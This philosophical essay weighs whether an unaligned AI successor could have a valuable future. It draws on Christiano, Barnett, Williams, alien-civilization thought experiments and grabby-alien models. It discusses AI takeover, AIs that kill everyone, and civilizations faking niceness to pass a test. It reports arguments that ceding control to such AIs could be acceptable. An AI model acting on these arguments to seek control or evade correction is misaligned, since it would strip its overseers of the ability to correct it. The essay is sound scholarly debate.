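Christiano had argued that humans care at least slightly about the wishes of whatever weak beings happen to exist, and that an AI might too. In the comments on Soares's post on cosmopolitan values, a user who posts as habryka doubted that humans would still care in this way after enough reflection. He compared this kindness to our concern for having one continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future, which makes sense now but may stop making sense once people can copy themselves and edit their memories.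 He suggested that "existing", "weak" and "preference" may be equally confused ideas. He thought it more likely than not that he himself would end up giving no special weight to beings that happened to be alive in 2022 over others that could have existed and seemed better.

Christiano didn't believe that humans would collectively abandon 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings, and he thought most people would reject so strong a claim about human nature. Another commenter offered some evidence against his view. The commenter hated factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their own money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens and would not trade one happy human for any number of happy chickens. People who feel sorry for farm animals may want the cruelty to end without wanting the animals to exist.

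One reply to habryka was that kindness could split into several ideas and still protect the weak. People who set out to help fish might disagree over whether to give them pleasure or something else, but some actions would be good under most versions of what they meant. This reply is strong when the choice is whether to kill a creature that wants to live, but weaker when the choice is between keeping that creature and using its resources to make a happier one, because the answer then depends on which version of kindness is meant.

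An agent may not be horrified by how reflection changes its values, even if others would be. This weakens someone else's argument that an agent with any kindness would refuse to reflect in a way that led somewhere horrifying. habryka pointed out that many people in effective altruism have reasoned their way to hedonistic utilitarianism and are content with it, while their reasoning appalls him. His example is better evidence than a thought experiment because it involves humans who started with similar feelings and diverged within ordinary lifetimes, but it is weak evidence of how common such changes would be.

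### Locking values in or letting them drift

People might prefer to fix human values as they are if reflection could make them strange. Bentham's Bulldog argues that keeping values roughly the same over very long periods would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share theirs. But if values change and nobody steers the change, the values that last will be those that spread best, and these may be far from anything we admire. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that alien values are inevitable unless we lock ours in, so they are no special objection to giving reflective AIs control.

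Human values may be bound to change, but some changes would destroy much more than others. A strange future society and an AI that only makes paperclips would both be alien to us, and someone who expects an alien future can still care a great deal which one arrives.

One compromise is to fix a few important values and let the rest drift. Bentham's Bulldog treats this as a version of another compromise, in which something like present human values govern our region of space while reflective AIs make the highest-stakes decisions elsewhere. But the two should be assessed separately, because the first fixes a few values everywhere and the second fixes all of them in one place.

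Someone would have to choose which few rights to make permanent. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. If each right independently had a 70 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 3 percent for a list of ten and about 34 percent for a list of three. He kept permanent rights out of the initial design and left any such rights to be determined by humanity's extrapolated volition.

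Even a correct rule, such as a permanent ban on slavery, needs interpreting. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that engineers could design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy serving. If later judges decide whether the ban covers these minds, its meaning can drift. If judges are bound by today's wording, people who never considered such minds will have settled the question forever.

The middle way works better for prohibitions than for goals. A permanent ban on torture would rule out some of the worst futures and probably few of the best. A rule that no generation may make its other values permanent would allow mistakes to be corrected, though the rule itself would have to be permanent. For similar reasons, Bentham's Bulldog wants any early transfer of power to AI to be reversible through a legal process, something like a constitutional convention. Such rules only set a minimum,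 since a paperclip maker that obeyed a ban on torture could still turn the galaxy into paperclips.

### Three readings of "continuous"

A successor's values might be continuous with ours because they have the same content, because they developed by a process that humans would endorse, or merely because they came from human values. How well each of the four invented successors does depends on which of these we mean by continuity.

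| | Same content | Endorsed process | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | Fails | Fails | Passes if humans gave it the goal |
| Strange society | Passes in part, since it values love, joy and long projects in forms of its own | Unclear, since nobody planned the steps but humans might approve of them | Passes if its AI ancestors learned their values from humans |
| Unfeeling explorer | Passes in part, since it values understanding and building | Fails for most people, who would refuse to give up experience | Passes if its aims came from human ones |
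| Reflective moralist | Fails if its conclusions stray far from ours | Passes if it began with human ideas and humans would endorse each change | Passes if it began with human ideas |

Requiring a successor's values to match ours in content is too strict for anyone who hopes that humanity will keep learning, because our own descendants might fail the test, and Galaxy Joe certainly would. Requiring only a shared origin is too lax, since a factory owner who orders an AI to make as many paperclips as possible has passed on a human wish. The remaining option is to require that the values come from an endorsed process, which can admit thoughtful descendants and exclude the paperclip maker.

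But it matters who has to approve of the changes, and when. If each generation only has to approve of the next, many small, agreeable steps might lead from us to a civilization devoted to making paperclips. Requiring approval from the people alive at the start, however, would have let the Americans of 1800 veto the America of 2000.

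## What we would say of an extraterrestrial civilization

Humans would have had no part in shaping the values of a civilization that evolved around another star, and many of those values would probably seem strange to us. Yet many people who dread an AI successor hope that such civilizations exist. If they disliked the AI only because its values were foreign, they should feel the same about the aliens. Imagining aliens is therefore a way to find out what people object to in an AI successor.

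### Alexander's list and the alien fleet

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) begins with two stories. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that we couldn't follow, quarrel over politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases all records of us because they contain useful atoms. Alexander expects something in between, and asks which features would decide whether he could accept it.

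He wants the successor to be conscious, because everything of value might be lost if consciousness disappeared forever. If information processing in general produces consciousness, anything clever enough to displace us would be conscious. But only a few kinds of processing might produce it, and in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, which current AIs lack. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to a single hive mind. He hopes the successor will have art, science and philosophy too. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would need physics, but art may come mostly from individuals showing off to one another, and music from a quirk of the human brain, so an AI optimized hard for one goal might have neither.

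Some people hope to secure these traits by merging with AI, but Alexander doubts that would work. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but today the human adds nothing. A partly human successor might likewise fall behind a fully artificial one.

Evolved aliens might well have everything on the list. Alexander supposes that they do, and that scientists detect their fleet heading for Earth and learn that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. Humans might be able to stop them with a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, who is sympathetic to digital life, would want to try. He points out that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the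 basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any question about which species is more advanced, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not use force.

Alexander is guessing how people would answer, but his guess seems safe. The fleet's crimes explain that answer without any appeal to its foreign values. Humans would have just as much reason to resist a fleet of human conquerors who shared all their tastes and principles. Alexander adds that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. He is right to treat the crime as evidence about their values, but human conquerors have founded societies that later produced valuable art and science.

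### Siding with one's own kind

People might resist aliens who would kill nobody, and rights don't explain why. Bernard Williams discusses such aliens in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He had written earlier that a refusal to put humans at the center must itself be a human refusal.

Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than other creatures. Humans matter more to us, and he thinks this needs no further support. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. The philosopher Peter Singer and others call this preference speciesism, by analogy with racism. Williams answers that racists who had to defend themselves invented further, false reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own.

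Singer would protect beings for the properties that make them persons, such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than for being human. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we happen to value them, being human should count too, since we also happen to value humanity. If they count because it is simply better for the universe to contain them, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view.

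He then imagines three kinds of visitor. Hostile aliens are an easy case, because we would defend ourselves. A harder case is aliens who are kind but have faces that seethe with what look like worms, and who hope to live very close to us and change the world to suit their tastes better. The hardest case is aliens who are good-looking, reasonable, and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs.

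Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, who would appeal to principles they share with the aliens, and resisters, who would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thinks we already have this idea of loyalty but seldom need to state it, because no other creature on Earth can answer with a loyalty of its own. He then asks what the collaborators would do if the wise aliens decided that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Having dismissed so many human attachments as prejudice, the collaborators could not be sure that their wish to survive was not prejudice too. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

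Grau (2016) quotes Singer's answer in *A Sensible Speciesism?*: "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks we should accept the removal of humanity if it really were the only way to avoid far greater injustice and misery. But collaborators can reject that conclusion and remain impartial, because an impartial principle can still forbid killing innocent people for the sake of a better world. The aliens could share that principle, which would also protect them from us. Williams himself allows that shared principles might recommend only a non-aggression pact. His argument is therefore strongest against people who judge everything by its results.

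### Savulescu's reply

Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, replied to Williams in 2009. According to Grau, he thought that racists only happen to offer further reasons. They could have treated race as a basic reason, as Williams treats humanity, and they would still have been wrong. Savulescu considers species membership arbitrary because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He thinks that if we discovered that half the people we know had silicon-based bodies, we would hardly care.

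Grau answers that we care about the everyday idea of a fellow human being, which is much older than genetics, and that the silicon neighbors would fall under it. This seems right, but it makes the boundary less useful for keeping machines out. If silicon neighbors count as human because they have shared our lives, an AI that had done so for long enough might count too.

Savulescu also changed the burning-building example. If we learned that the people inside were permanently unconscious, we would not send everything we had. He concludes that the original example moves us because it contains persons, not because they are human. He allows that people might resist alien killers out of self-interest even if morality favored the aliens. Grau objects that Williams asked whether impartial morality could justify resistance, and that Savulescu gives up on morality with this answer. Savulescu also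 suggests that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

He later took a milder position with two colleagues in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016). They imagine a permanently unconscious human in one room of the burning building and a benevolent extraterrestrial in another. They think a rescuer who can save only one must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is conscious too, it seems plausible that the rescuer may choose the human, much as a man may save his drowning brother before two strangers.

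Their tentative justification is that humans developed the capacities that make them persons over a long biological and cultural history shared only with other humans. The reasons this gives are weak and apply only after we have met our stronger duties to persons of every kind. An AI trained on human writing would be an awkward case, because it would have inherited much of our cultural history without living through it.

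On this model, partiality can break a tie over whom to rescue, but it doesn't show that an alien's life is worth less. The alien would have the same reason to rescue its own kind.

### Being killed, losing what is ours, and a worse future

People who would fight Alexander's fleet may object to being killed, to losing something of their own, or to the future that would follow. The table separates these objections by varying what the newcomers do.

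| What happens | Humans are killed | Humans lose what is theirs | The future is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fleet kills everyone and founds a splendid civilization | Yes | Yes | No |
| Williams's benevolent aliens take charge, and everyone is happier | No | Yes | No |
| Joyful aliens settle a galaxy that humans could never reach | No | No | No |
| Machines that feel nothing take that galaxy before the joyful aliens arrive | No | No | Yes |
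| A paperclip maker built on Earth kills everyone and spreads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hardly anyone would be sorry to learn of a civilization of joyful aliens, though its values might be as foreign as any AI's. This suggests that people don't object to foreign values alone. An AI that turns everything into paperclips provokes every objection at once, so we can learn little from our horror at it about which objection matters.

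Losing something of ours can be serious even if its replacement is better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid, which we might refuse to demolish even if a finer one could be built only on the same spot, and with an old dining table that a family keeps because of the conversations held around it. Cohen thought we should preserve human beings both because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias, but thought that whoever chose the gain should still mourn the loss.

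A person with this attitude might oppose every successor, including descendants who had inherited human values but replaced ordinary people. She might also accept a strange successor that left Earth and its neighborhood alone. Someone who mainly objects to being killed could accept any successor that came to power peacefully. Only a person who objects because she expects a worse future is making a claim about the successor's values, and she has to explain what is wrong with them.

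### Aliens who eat their children

The joyful aliens are an easy case because they are described as joyful. Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide*, written to illustrate points about the nature of morality, presents aliens who are admirable in many ways but horrifying in one.

In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets an alien one beside an exploded star. The human commander tells himself that no species could reach the stars without understanding the prisoner's dilemma. The aliens seem to understand it, since they leave their defenses down and send what looks like a large part of their library. The crew then finds that the library is full of recordings of adults eating children. A parent may spawn a hundred children, and only about one survives. The children are old enough to talk, and they plead and scream. Their parents love them and regard overcoming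 that love as the holiest sacrifice.

One of the crew works out how this evolved. The aliens' ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and tribes kept all their young in a shared pen. Each parent did best by putting as many children as possible into the pen, but the tribe raised more survivors if it culled some and fed the rest properly. Tribes therefore punished anyone who hid a child or showed mercy. As their societies grew more complex, evolution reused the emotions behind this rule for honor, friendship and loyalty. Their word for "good" means "eating children". When technology let them have only one child each, they refused.

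Yudkowsky's story exposes a gap in the argument that evolved aliens would be decent because they would have to cooperate, though it is not evidence that such a species exists. These aliens cooperate better than humans do and have had no wars since one in which the users of science killed everyone else. Selection can favor cooperation without determining which feelings enforce it. In the aliens' own science fiction, wise elders explain that no species could evolve intelligence and cooperation without eating babies. Humans who infer from their own case that advanced minds must be kind could be making the same mistake.

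A judge who added up welfare could call these aliens' future good only if each adult life outweighed about ninety-nine short lives that ended in terror. She might reasonably decide that such a future was worse than an empty galaxy. If the adults instead ate their young before the young could feel anything, and nothing else changed, she might admire the civilization.

A third species in the novella has abolished its own pain and offers to abolish humanity's, much like Williams's benevolent aliens. In one of the story's two endings, the crew destroys a star with billions of people living around it, accepting a great many deaths to escape the offer and keep what is theirs.

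### Evolved aliens and trained AIs

Someone choosing between an evolved alien civilization and an AI successor, knowing nothing else about either, would be comparing two kinds of similarity to us. The aliens would have evolved, as we did, so it is a fair guess that they feel something. An AI trained on human writing would share much of our culture, but it might not care about any of it and might feel nothing.

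Suppose, with invented figures, that the aliens have a 90 percent chance of being conscious and, if they are, a 30 percent chance of wanting a world that we would value. Suppose the AI's corresponding chances are 45 and 60 percent. Each then has a 27 percent chance of meeting both conditions, but we would mainly doubt the aliens' values and the AI's consciousness.

People can work on an AI before it has power, which is a large advantage over an alien civilization that would already be formed when we met it. The AI's makers can choose what to train it on, study how it behaves and decline to give it control. This advantage matters little if they don't use the time well. Alexander thinks the AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to won't appear by default, and that making one takes the same kind of work as learning to trust it. Christiano has imagined combining the two kinds of kinship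 by letting a civilization evolve inside a computer simulation and then handing it control.

Aliens who reach us may be AIs rather than members of an evolved species. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) studies how quickly self-copying machines could spread between galaxies, and distinguishes their expansion from that of a living species looking for pleasant worlds. If evolved species often lose control to AIs they didn't mean to build, as Bostrom suggested they might, many of the universe's settlers will be those AIs, which neither share our culture nor evolved as we did. Anyone who expects human-made AI to go badly should therefore be wary of assuming that aliens in general will do better.

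### Whether others would settle the same space

Aliens also matter when judging an AI successor because they might use whatever it didn't take. Hanson's theory of grabby aliens gives an estimate of how likely this is. "Grabby" civilizations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another such civilization displaces them.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early in the universe's history. They assume that life had to pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps in time T then grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would be a million times as likely to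 produce a civilization. Many small stars last much longer than the sun, so most civilizations should appear far in the future. Our early arrival would not be surprising if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, because species like ours can arise only in space that nobody has taken.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilizations appear by assuming that the date we appeared is typical. They infer that these civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because the territories of slower ones would look large in our sky and we see none. Fast civilizations would arrive soon after their light does, which leaves little time to see them coming. On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and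 we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The weak point is the assumption about hard steps, which other researchers have "forcefully challenged", as Kipping notes. His own model doesn't use it. The model's only inputs are the rate at which waves of expansion start, their speed, and the earliest date they could start. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if they began in more than about one galaxy in a million. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough, because a wave ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume.

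So the answer depends heavily on a rate that nobody knows. Looking at the sky doesn't settle it, because a lack of visible giant civilizations does not rule out machines that expand quietly, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out.

The figure that matters for a successor is how much of the space humanity would have settled would go to other civilizations if ours never came to exist. Maxime Riché uses such models to estimate it in a 2025 series that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Riché's best guess is 84 percent. The conservative estimate is 64 percent, based on a 2019 analysis by Finnveden in which 36 percent of that space is lost if humanity disappears.

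Both figures depend on a disputed theory of choice. If a person counts only the effects she causes, she should care most about possible worlds with few civilizations, because humanity could settle the most space there, and other civilizations would settle little of it if humanity did not. If she instead believes that exact copies of her elsewhere in a vast universe will choose as she does, worlds with many civilizations matter more to her, because they contain more copies. Riché's estimates are based on the second way of counting, and Riché accepts that on the first, other civilizations would probably not settle most of the space humanity left.

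Earth may stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so a second intelligent species could evolve here if humanity died out. But stars would keep burning out in the meantime, so a civilization that settled the galaxy later would have fewer resources to use.

### What empty space is worth

Suppose a human-run future is worth 1, p is the chance that others would settle the space if nobody from Earth did, and their future would be worth a. Leaving the space empty is then worth p × a, which is 0.2 if p is 0.5 and a is 0.4. A successor that expands takes the space from whoever would have come later, so in that case it is worse than no successor if its future is worth less than 0.2.

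Riché's percentages are shares of space, not chances that others come, but they can take the place of p in the same product.

| Chance or share that others would settle (p) | Value of their future against ours (a) | Value of leaving the space empty (p × a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

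The fifth row is based on what Riché calls the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, that other civilizations would on average get as much value from each unit of resources as ours would. A successor would then have to be nearly as good as humanity to be better than no successor. In the last row, the neighbors resemble the aliens who eat their children. Even a paperclip maker that felt nothing, with a future worth 0, would then be better than an empty galaxy, because it would keep the neighbors out.

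Whether the strange society passes the threshold depends on how good a human-run future would be. With the figures invented for it earlier, the society's future was worth 10 percent of the best possible one. If a human-run future would be worth half of the best, a threshold of 0.2 is also 10 percent of the best, and the strange society is exactly as good as no successor. If a human-run future would be worth only a fifth of the best, the threshold falls to 4 percent, and the strange society easily passes.

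The calculation also tests whether someone's views are consistent. A person who thinks that any future without human values is worth almost nothing should set a close to zero, since aliens would not have human values either. She then has no reason to regret that a paperclip maker leaves aliens no room. A person who does regret it believes that some aliens would make good use of the galaxies. She therefore accepts that a civilization with values foreign to ours could have a good future, so her case against an AI successor has to rest on something other than its foreign values.

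The threshold covers only the use of distant resources, so it doesn't count the harm to living people if a successor kills them. Having "no successor" need not mean extinction, since humans could survive on Earth while nobody from Earth expanded into space. An AI that took control but stayed near home would leave the rest of the universe to others.

As a precaution, Riché suggests that developers try to replace an AI's instrumental wish to spread through space with an active desire not to, and remove that desire later if the AI proved willing to accept correction. This would help most with something like the paperclip maker, whose future falls below the threshold unless the alien neighbors are dreadful or very unlikely to come. But developers would have to instill one particular desire in an AI that had failed to acquire the others they intended. If they succeeded, and the AI's descendants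 would otherwise have become the strange society, they might also be preventing something good.

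## How much weight an AI with unintended values deserves

Comparing an unaligned AI with an empty galaxy requires an estimate of how good the AI's future would be. Many people who work on AI safety value that future at zero, while Barnett sees little reason to value it less than a human-run one. Paul Christiano looked for an answer in between in his 2018 essay on good successors, and much of the later discussion starts from that essay.

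### Christiano's measure

Christiano gave two reasons it could be good for AI systems to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. The AIs might be aligned, so that their goals serve ours, or it might be good in itself for these particular AIs to get what they want. He spent most of his time on the first but thought the second was a plausible Plan B. If forced to guess, he said, he would estimate that the second recovers 25 percent of the expected value that people lose by building an unaligned AI. He added that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent.

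He also defined a "good successor" as an AI that he would rather put in control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9. If a human-run future with an aligned AI achieves half of what is possible and the strange society's future achieves a tenth, the strange society's future is worth only 0.2 on this scale, which fails the test even though it is much better than extinction.

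An average of 25 percent could mean that every unaligned AI is mediocre, or that one in four is about as good as an aligned AI and the rest are worthless. In the second case, it would be very useful to know which ones are good. Christiano leaned toward something like the second possibility. He thought that if there are any good successors, there are probably many, and that where the boundary lies between good and bad ones might be the most important question in moral philosophy.

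Christiano did not think people should settle this question by sympathy. Optimists picture AIs as our children, spreading through space and making their own kind of art. He thought it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing something like profit, though he considered neither comparison accurate. Companies will be able to train AIs to seem lovable, and he worried that people who doubted a lovable but profit-driven AI would look like moral monsters. *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*, a commentary written in 2023 with help from GPT-4, adds to his essay that a corporation operates under laws backed by a state, and that nobody can copy a child a million times.

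### The golden rule

Christiano's case for accepting some unaligned AIs begins with the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. He thinks the rule is more than a policy of trading favors, because he wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can do little for him in return. He has similar intuitions about aliens and would hesitate to let the people of Earth exploit the people of Alpha Centauri.

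He then compares an unaligned AI to an alien civilization. We start with all the power only because we got here first. If we use it to prevent any unaligned AI from ever existing, and alignment turns out to be hard, we may seriously risk going extinct or ending up with an AI that nobody likes. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control to an alien mind.

The weakest step is the comparison with aliens. Christiano said he would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as we did. We could then imagine not knowing which civilization we belonged to, and we would all want control to go to one that survived. But a language model trained by a company does not come from that range, and he admitted that the differences make the situation very confusing.

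The golden rule also applies most clearly to beings who exist. If people never build a certain AI, nobody exists to complain. Christiano can answer that the rule is about which policy we would choose before knowing who we would be, and that someone who might have been the AI would want the policy to allow its creation. But the same reasoning seems to give every possible mind a claim to be created, including the paperclip maker.

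### A civilization grown in a simulation

Christiano described a way to evolve an AI that really did come from the same range as us. Developers would start a simulation of Earth and let evolution run, restarting as often as needed, until it produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours. They would then show its members the real world and put them in charge. Because the new rulers would run on computers, they might live a thousand times faster than we do. They would be safe from ecological collapse, and any AI they built would not think much faster than they did, so aligning it should be easier. Christiano called the method "hideously intractable" and the whole line of argument "completely insane". He used it to test whether any unaligned AI could be a good successor.

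If every civilization did this, they would swap homes, and nobody would have to take the 10 percent risk of extinction. But some civilizations would keep their own planet and also accept someone else's. Suppose there are 100 civilizations, half of them nice and half mean, and that a simulated civilization is equally likely to be either. The table shows how many planets each group ends up with on average.

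| What the nice civilizations do | Planets run by nice civilizations | Planets run by mean civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 percent risk, as the mean ones do | 45 | 45 |
| Hand over to any simulated civilization | 25 | 70 |
| Hand over only to a nice one | 50 | 45 |

Nice civilizations would end up much worse off by handing over control unconditionally than by risking extinction. Christiano therefore wanted developers to test the simulated civilization and give it control only if it was nice, meaning that it would itself have handed control to a nice civilization rather than risk extinction. A civilization that would hand control to anyone fails the test, because choosing it amounts to choosing at random.

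If only a tenth of civilizations passed, developers would need about ten attempts. Christiano thought they could save effort by simulating the people and groups who would make the key decisions. He guessed that developers could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

A commenter pointed out that a perfect simulation must use less computing power than the civilization running it, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilizations unless the developers relied on prediction. But nobody understands alien societies well enough to predict them, and the commenter suspected that learning to do so might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution would have enough computing power for a great many experiments. The developers could learn how a person would react to the result of an enormous calculation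 by showing her a made-up result, which takes little more computing power than simulating her brain.

The same commenter described the civilizations as a network through which control passes until somebody either secures a good future or fails. Suppose each civilization has a 30 percent chance of securing a good future itself, a 60 percent chance of handing over control, and a 10 percent chance of disaster. If g is the chance that things end well, then g = 0.3 + 0.6g, so g is 0.75. If a fifth of handovers go by mistake to a civilization that ruins everything, then g = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 × g, so g falls to about 0.58. The test for niceness has to be good because errors can happen at every handover.

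It is also unclear what the test should measure. The 2023 commentary objects that Christiano's essay relies heavily on the word "nice", which is hard to define even among humans. A civilization that suspected it was being watched might also fake niceness. The developers could hide the test by giving their subjects a convincing sky and fossil record, but such a large deception would be a strange way to begin a relationship based on the golden rule.

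The commentary also raises a concern about suffering inside the simulation, which would multiply if the simulated civilizations ran simulations of their own. Ten attempts would produce about nine civilizations that failed. Shutting them down could mean killing billions of people because they were no nicer than their neighbors. Letting them run would be kinder, but someone would have to pay for it indefinitely. The procedure therefore has moral drawbacks that even a good result does not cancel.

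Still, the thought experiment challenges the claim that a good successor must have values continuous with humanity's. Christiano asks whether, if a civilization from a rerun of evolution would be a good successor, it would matter if its planet were 10 percent smaller than ours, or if the developers had picked random events that favored life. His weak intuition was that such details make no great moral difference. Someone who disagrees has to explain which details do matter, and why our own history happened to have the right ones.

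### Good directly and good indirectly

Christiano also argued from updateless decision theory, on which a person follows the policy she would have chosen before learning which position she was in. She might have been in the simulated civilization, so she would choose a policy of mutual generosity. He thought even someone who counts only the effects she causes should take the argument seriously. If each civilization at our stage ran ten simulations that reached the same stage, ten out of eleven such civilizations would be simulated. We would then probably be taking the test ourselves, and being nice would be how we got out of the simulation.

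The second argument works only if someone runs these simulations, which is doubtful because the method's inventor thinks it is intractable. It also assumes that the testers can tell real niceness from a good imitation.

In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai distinguished two ways a successor might be good. A directly good successor does things with our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good one may do nothing we enjoy, but handing it control is correlated with distant civilizations handing control to AIs that share our values. The strange society would be directly good to a judge who values joy in unfamiliar forms. A simulated civilization that such a judge did not value might still be indirectly good if it was nice in Christiano's sense. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirect goodness but thought the line between the two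 was blurred.

Wei Dai also asked whether Christiano was counting niceness twice. Suppose a person feels that an alien's welfare should count about 30 percent as much as a human's. She might count this as one of her values, then add another 30 percent because she concludes from decision theory that she should cooperate with aliens, and reach a total of 60 percent. But if her original feeling was already a rough sense that cooperation would benefit her, the right total is closer to 30. Christiano mostly accepted this. He said he had the golden rule as an intuition before he separated values from decision theory, so if decision theory explained the intuition, it would be weaker evidence about his values. He thought he might endorse some double counting anyway.

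The worry applies well beyond simulated civilizations. Someone might argue that unaligned AIs deserve weight because they are moral patients, because we would want the same in their place, and because distant minds might reward us. These may be three versions of the same intuition.

### Whether an acceptable successor is aligned after all

One of Christiano's readers thought the question was confused. The reader argued that if we would hand the universe to a simulated civilization, we must expect it to share our values closely enough to make something we like. On this view, an AI is valuable only if its values are similarly close to ours, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

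Another reader pointed out that Christiano uses "aligned" in the narrow sense, for an AI that is trying to do what people want. The simulated civilization is not trying to do that. The first reader replied that trying doesn't matter, because an AI's worth depends on what it does.

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Under the broad definition, every successor we approve of is aligned by definition, even the strange society whose members have never thought about us. The narrow definition captures a practical difference. If humans found that they had misjudged what was good, an aligned AI would change course when they said so, but an admirable alien civilization might not. For this reason, Christiano preferred an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor.

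A third reader proposed asking, "could I imagine wanting that by only changing non-essential facts?" A human judge can imagine having been born into the strange society and loving its eleven-partner bonds. To imagine wanting only paperclips, she would have to remove nearly everything about herself. But she might also imagine having been born among Yudkowsky's aliens and thinking it holy to eat children. The test therefore needs a list of essential facts. The judge's list would presumably include mercy, but the reader who proposed the test had no list to offer.

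### Barnett's three perspectives

Barnett judges unaligned AI more favorably than Christiano does, and his argument doesn't rely on simulations. In his 2024 post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers what three moral views imply. Total utilitarianism combined with a concern for the far future gives the most weight to filling the cosmos with happy beings. What he calls human species preservationism gives the most weight to the survival of the human species, and near-termism to the lives of people who exist now or soon will.

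Alignment is clearly valuable on the second and third views, because an AI that shares human preferences will not want humans to die. The two views differ over delay. A species preservationist might delay a cure for aging by 100 years, even though billions of people would die in the meantime, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. A near-termist would find this appalling.

Near-termists may even accept large risks. Barnett cites work by the economist Chad Jones in which people with one common kind of preference would accept a one in three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. A simple model shows where such figures come from. Suppose death is worth 0, a present life is worth 5, and a life c times as rich is worth 5 + ln(c). A life ten times as rich is then worth 7.3, so a gamble on it is acceptable if the risk of death is below 1 − 5/7.3, or about 32 percent. If a life c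 times as rich is instead worth 6 − 1/c, its value never exceeds 6, and nobody should accept a risk above 17 percent. Jones found that people with this second kind of preference are much more cautious unless AI also makes their lives longer.

Barnett finds the total utilitarian and near-termist views the most plausible. He rejects species preservationism as speciesist, a charge Bernard Williams would have accepted without embarrassment.

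He argues that total utilitarians should be roughly neutral about alignment work. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxy without a civilization, but an AI that killed everyone would probably build a new one. To a utilitarian, that civilization's preferences would count as much as ours. He adds that aligned and unaligned AIs would learn from much the same human text, so alignment might not make an AI less alien in the ways that matter. Some human values also work against utilitarian aims. For example, most people want to preserve wild places, while an AI that didn't care about them could use the land for data centers full of happy minds.

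These points are reasons for doubt, but together they don't justify neutrality. One of two futures may be far better even if we can't tell which. One of Barnett's commenters offered a simple model in which human values have the advantage. Suppose there are a million possible value systems and people hold a thousand of them, including the judge's own. An aligned AI gives the judge's values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI that picks its values at random gives them, on average, a weight of one in a million, however many it picks. In this model, aligned AI therefore serves the judge a thousand times better on average.

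Barnett's point about human text weakens this model. If an unaligned AI had a 50% chance of absorbing the same thousand value systems and otherwise picked at random, it would do about half as well as an aligned one. He also asked whether the commenter felt the same about the next generation of humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and could vanish again. The commenter said he would be sorry if future people cared only about war and glory, but expected to have more in common with them than with an AI. So the two disagree mainly about how much an AI learns from us, and experiments can help settle this.

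### What people would do with aligned AI

Comparing an unaligned AI with an ideal human future may make the AI look worse than it is. Barnett argued in an earlier post that if engineers solve alignment, people will use AI mostly to buy more of what they already buy. In 2019, a typical American household spent 3.1 percent of its budget on gifts and charity. Barnett expects people to settle space for profit rather than to fill it with happy beings. Cheap AI labor might depend on suffering, as cheap meat does, and most people who dislike factory farming still eat meat.

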